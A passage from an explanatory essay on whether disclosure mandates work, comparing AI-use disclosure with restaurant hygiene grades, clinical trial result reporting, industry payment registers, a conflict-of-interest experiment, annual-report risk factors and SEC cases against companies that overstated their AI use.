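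A mark also doesn't show whether an image misleads anyone, even if it records that AI altered the image, and a real video with a false caption can mislead people without any use of AI. Colorado requires campaign advertisements to carry the disclosure in the file's metadata as well as on the advertisement itself. The metadata would help a platform or an investigator, but not somebody watching television. Marks are even harder to check in games, because a studio combines thousands of separate files into one product and a buyer has no practical way to inspect the marks on each file.

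## Older disclosure mandates: which worked and which became boilerplate

Governments required people to disclose unflattering facts long before AI, and researchers have measured the effects of several of these rules. Restaurant hygiene grades, clinical trial results, researchers' payments from industry and risk warnings in company reports are useful to compare because they differ in who produces the disclosure and what happens when it is missing or false.

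### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display their inspection results. From January 1998, a score of 90 to 100 earned an A card, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its numerical score.

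An inspector decides what goes on a restaurant's card. The inspector arrives unannounced, starts from 100 and deducts points for violations on a fixed list, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. The owner can clean the kitchen or pay $161 for another inspection, but can't soften the wording or decide that the rule covers only other restaurants. New York employers that use hiring software, by contrast, decide for themselves whether their disclosure rule covers them.

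*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that compulsory hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. The cards gave owners a financial reason to improve. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

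Some cities in the county took months to make display compulsory, and until they did, owners there could hide a bad card. Scores in those cities still rose by 3.25 points. This could be the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, because buyers can verify an official card. But the owners may have been preparing for compulsory display, and Jin and Leslie don't treat the result as strong evidence either way.

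The system is expensive. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the county carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003. By then 83% of restaurants had an A, up from 58% when the programme began.

How the grade reaches people also matters. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, compared with those that scored higher. An alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second one. The city already had the scores, so the gain came from showing them to people choosing where to eat.

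### The disputed fall in hospital admissions

Higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie tested this with hospital records and found that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Politicians and officials were quick to cite that number. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the health result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

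The 20% rests on a comparison between Los Angeles and the rest of California:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before).

If admissions fell from 100 to 70 in Los Angeles and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the grades would be −30 − (−10), or 20 fewer admissions. This estimate is sound only if admissions would have changed by the same amount in both places without the grades. The real analysis also used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison.

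Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards had not reduced admissions for foodborne illness. Southern California had an exceptionally large salmonella outbreak in the years before grading. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the cards were introduced. The original data began in 1995 and so missed most of the outbreak. The same calculation produced nearly the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

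They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions moved together outside Los Angeles. After they corrected this and added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, the estimated effect of compulsory grades shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically different from zero.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They concede that the fall is not significant when compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may have affected restaurants there too. Restaurant chains operate across county lines, so this is possible. But an outbreak that was already fading explains the pattern without any spillover, so the health effect now looks unproven.

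Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding is more secure than the score finding, because Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital result to rule out lenient inspectors as the cause of higher scores. Without that result, some of the rise could be grade inflation. In an earlier article on New York's grades, Ho concluded that inspectors differed too much for the grades to be reliable. Independent inspections prevent owners from lying, but someone still has to check the inspectors' grading.

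### Trial results and a registry of who owes them

Drug companies and universities have reasons to keep quiet about disappointing trials. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them more than $10,000 for each day they are late. It was unclear exactly which trials the law covered until a detailed rule settled the question in 2017. Results from the first trials under that rule were due in January 2018.

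Compliance is much easier to measure for trial reporting than for AI use. The registry lists the trials, so anyone can count those past their deadline without results. A trial that looks overdue only because its entry is wrong still counts as a breach, so sponsors can't escape by keeping poor records.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%). Including late reports, 63.8% of the trials had reported results, and 1,523 had not. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

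Some of this failure to report looks more like neglect than concealment. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time, and companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. A large company has staff to meet such deadlines, while a hospital researcher with one trial may not know they exist. In France, 69% of private trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with only 21% of public ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

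Companies' overdue trials, however, were more likely than anyone else's to stay unreported, so companies are not simply more honest. This pattern is consistent with companies reporting routinely but withholding a few results on purpose, although the data can't show motives.

### Fines that nobody has levied

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record that it had collected any. Reporting a single trial's results a year late could have cost about $4.4 million at the daily rate then in force. In the cost model, S was very large and the violations were publicly visible, but p was close to zero because nobody acted on them.

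The FDA has become somewhat more active since. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary warnings between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on those eight notices lists no penalties. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October 2026, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). When a campaign group petitioned for tougher enforcement, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

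In March 2026 the FDA instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, thinks the agency had never contacted most of the institutions about their duty to report results. An agency spokesperson told RAPS that the aim was voluntary compliance (*FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*).

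Reporting seems to have improved. DeVito and colleagues found that 36.2% of trials due to report results in 2019 had not done so. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports an FDA estimate of 29.6% for studies very probably required to report, and TranspariMED gives 21.5% from an independent tracker. But the three figures don't cover the same trials, and the share missing results falls with time alone because sponsors can report late. In September 2019 no trial under the new rule was more than about 20 months overdue, while by 2026 some sponsors had had eight years to report.

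Public exposure has not clearly helped. DeVito and colleagues built a website that names every overdue trial and ranks sponsors by their record. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science still updates it because, it says, the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly (*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*). The share of trials reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019, while the tracker was running. Without a comparison group of untracked sponsors, we can't tell whether the share would otherwise have dropped. The tracker's clearest benefit is that it gives a list of names to any regulator, funder or journalist who wants to act.

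A law without fines may still be better than no law. In October 2020, 89.6% of the overdue trials run by 30 leading British universities had no results on the American registry, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The American law covered only four of those trials. British universities differ from American sponsors in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap in reporting to the law.

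The record is best where sponsors needed something from the regulator. Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors of trials supporting the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 that came under them, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. The FDA had already seen these results when it approved the drugs, so the companies had little hope of hiding them from the agency. The record looks weaker for more recent approvals. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took more than a year to appear, on average.

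A posted result can also be wrong. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the registry with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of trials. The comparison doesn't establish which version was right, and many discrepancies may be trivial. But readers can find them only because the results appear in both places.

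### Payments that a public register records

Medical journals ask authors to declare payments from industry, on much the same forms they now use for AI disclosure. For a long time, readers had only the author's word. Since 2013, American law has required drug and device companies to report what they pay to doctors, and the government publishes the figures in a database called Open Payments. Companies can be fined for leaving a payment out. Readers can therefore check an author's declaration against what the companies reported.

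In *Association of Compensation From the Surgical and Medical Device Industry to Physicians and Self-declared Conflict of Interest* (2018), Ziai, Pigazzi and colleagues compared the payments doctors received with the conflicts of interest they declared. They took the 100 doctors who had received the most from ten large device companies in 2015, with a median payment of about $96,000, and read the articles those doctors published the following year. The payments were relevant to 225 articles, and authors declared them in 84 (37%).

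An author is less likely to forget $96,000 than a free lunch. Some of the omissions may still have been honest, because the researchers decided which payments were relevant and the authors may have disagreed. The sample is also extreme. *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Oncologist Authors of Reports of Clinical Drug Trials* (Wayant, Turner and colleagues, 2018) studied a more ordinary group, American cancer doctors who had written up drug trials. About a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor, and the relevance of those payments is hard to dispute.

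A public register didn't make authors honest by itself. An editor can look up an American doctor in it within minutes, but journals have generally kept relying on the disclosure form. The register matters when somebody uses it, as in September 2018, when *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in industry payments in dozens of articles. He resigned within days.

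Nothing like Open Payments exists for AI use. The closest equivalent would be a log kept by the company that supplies the chatbot, and few authors would want their editors to read it.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict and then exaggerated

Even a true declaration can leave the reader worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this with an experiment in which participants called estimators guessed how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Other participants, called advisers, could examine the jar closely before sending the estimator a suggested value.

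The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately. They paid the rest more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of those cases the estimator was told about this incentive.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

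Disclosure made estimators more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest and $3.35 below it when they didn't, a difference of $2.67. But advisers whose conflict was disclosed inflated their advice by $4.00 more than other advisers did, so the estimators who were told about the conflict guessed higher and earned less than those who weren't.

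Cain and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. An adviser who expects the advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate. Or the adviser may feel less guilty about giving biased advice to someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

The participants were anonymous strangers guessing at coins, and a surgeon with a reputation to protect might behave better. The advisers also couldn't turn down the conflict of interest. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare*, having to disclose led more of them to avoid the conflict. Disclosure therefore did some good by changing what advisers chose to do beforehand, rather than how readers reacted to it.

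The parallel risk with AI is that an author who has declared a chatbot's help will feel less obliged to check what it wrote. The coin experiment is a reason to test for this effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect occurs, because authors usually want their papers to be right, whereas the advisers in the experiment were paid for errors.

### Risk factors in annual reports

Publicly traded American companies must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports, and they have a strong legal reason to list too many. A 1995 law protects them from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they attached meaningful warnings. Adding another paragraph takes little effort, and plaintiffs may cite its omission in a lawsuit. Patent lawyers submit hundreds of references for the same reason.

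*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Three topics, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all of the growth. The text also became more repetitive, more like other companies' reports and more like the previous year's. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried to curb this in 2020. Companies must now put risks that could apply to anyone under a separate heading at the end, and must add a summary if their risk factors run to more than 15 pages.

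The boilerplate still contains information, mostly where it changes. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared each company's report with its previous one. Companies that rewrote their text tended to do worse afterwards, and changes to the risk factors were especially predictive. A portfolio that bought the companies with unchanged wording and bet against the others would have earned up to 1.88% a month beyond what ordinary risk explains. Investors could have missed returns that large only if most of them weren't comparing the documents.

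Specific warnings also get more attention than vague ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, counted the names, places, dates and amounts in each risk-factor section and found that share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific sections.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the statements were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing about the risk. A warning that AI may create legal and competitive problems is true of nearly every business, so it can't help an investor choose between two of them. The statement that appeared in 95 conference papers has the same defect.

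### Companies that overstated their AI use

Authors tend to hide their use of AI because admitting it puts them at a disadvantage. A company raising money is tempted to do the opposite and declare AI use that never took place, because investors like AI. In the cost model, D is negative for such a company.

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first two cases over false claims about AI use. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had claimed for years that it fed its clients' personal data into AI to predict which companies would succeed, but it had not done so. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two settled for a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

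According to the SEC, Delphia told the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had never used client data in this way, but kept telling the public that it did. The examiners could detect the discrepancy because they could require an answer and look at the firm's records, which customers reading the website could not do.

Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, said its product removed the need for staff to take orders. The SEC found in January 2025 that the great majority of orders had needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that contractors in the Philippines had completed them by hand.

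Saniger allegedly claimed AI use that wasn't real, while an author who passes off a chatbot's paragraphs as their own hides AI use that was. A rule that only requires people to say whether they used AI is equally weak against both. But the regulator had an advantage over editors, because false claims of AI use are easier to disprove than false denials. A company that says it has an AI system should be able to produce it, while an author who says they used no AI has nothing to produce.

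These few cases don't show how common overstatement is, because the SEC pursues the ones it can prove. The penalties have been small compared with the money at stake.

### Whether disclosure mandates can work at all

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure mandates nearly always fail. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that a mandate works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, the discloser states them properly, and the reader notices them, understands them and uses them well. Most people don't want to study a mortgage or a medical consent form, and many couldn't follow it if they tried. The documents are too long, and there are too many of them. Lawmakers keep adding more because a mandate costs the government little and offends hardly anyone. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think shortening the forms doesn't solve the problem,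 because the choices themselves are complicated.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of what people do anyway. For a policy to have any effect, readers must get the information in a usable form when they are making a decision and change their choice because of it, and disclosers must then notice the change and improve in response.

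Restaurant grades were Fung, Graham and Weil's model case. Customers see the card at the door, A restaurants earn more, and owners try to get an A. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who later doubted the fall in illness, once described the Los Angeles result as an "emblem of simplification", as Ho and colleagues note. The reanalysis weakens Fung, Graham and Weil's argument most, because it removes the evidence that their best example made anyone healthier. It doesn't affect the evidence that customers and owners responded to the cards. Other report cards have had mixed results even when the information was accurate. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which nursing home ratings barely changed patients' choices, and another which concluded that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated.

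Neither account fully fits trial reporting. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe readers overwhelmed by disclosure, but the people who review medical evidence are experts who badly want the data. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's other warning, that disclosers may not comply, fits well. Fung, Graham and Weil would say the second half of the cycle is broken. A reviewer who finds no results can complain but has no business to take elsewhere, and the FDA has not made up for that lack of pressure.

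Many authors leave payments out of their declarations, and the coin experiment suggests that readers who do learn of a conflict won't know how much to discount. Readers can't tell from "Dr Smith received fees from the manufacturer" whether to believe nine tenths of the article or half of it. A restaurant's hygiene grade is far easier to act on, because diners can choose another restaurant nearby.

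Risk factors are Ben-Shahar and Schneider's strongest example here. The documents are enormous and mostly repeat the previous year's text, and even professional investors seem to overlook the changes that matter. But the same research suggests that some people can use these disclosures, since investors respond to specific warnings and software can compare this year's text with last year's in seconds. A small shareholder who reads one report without the previous year's will mostly see boilerplate.
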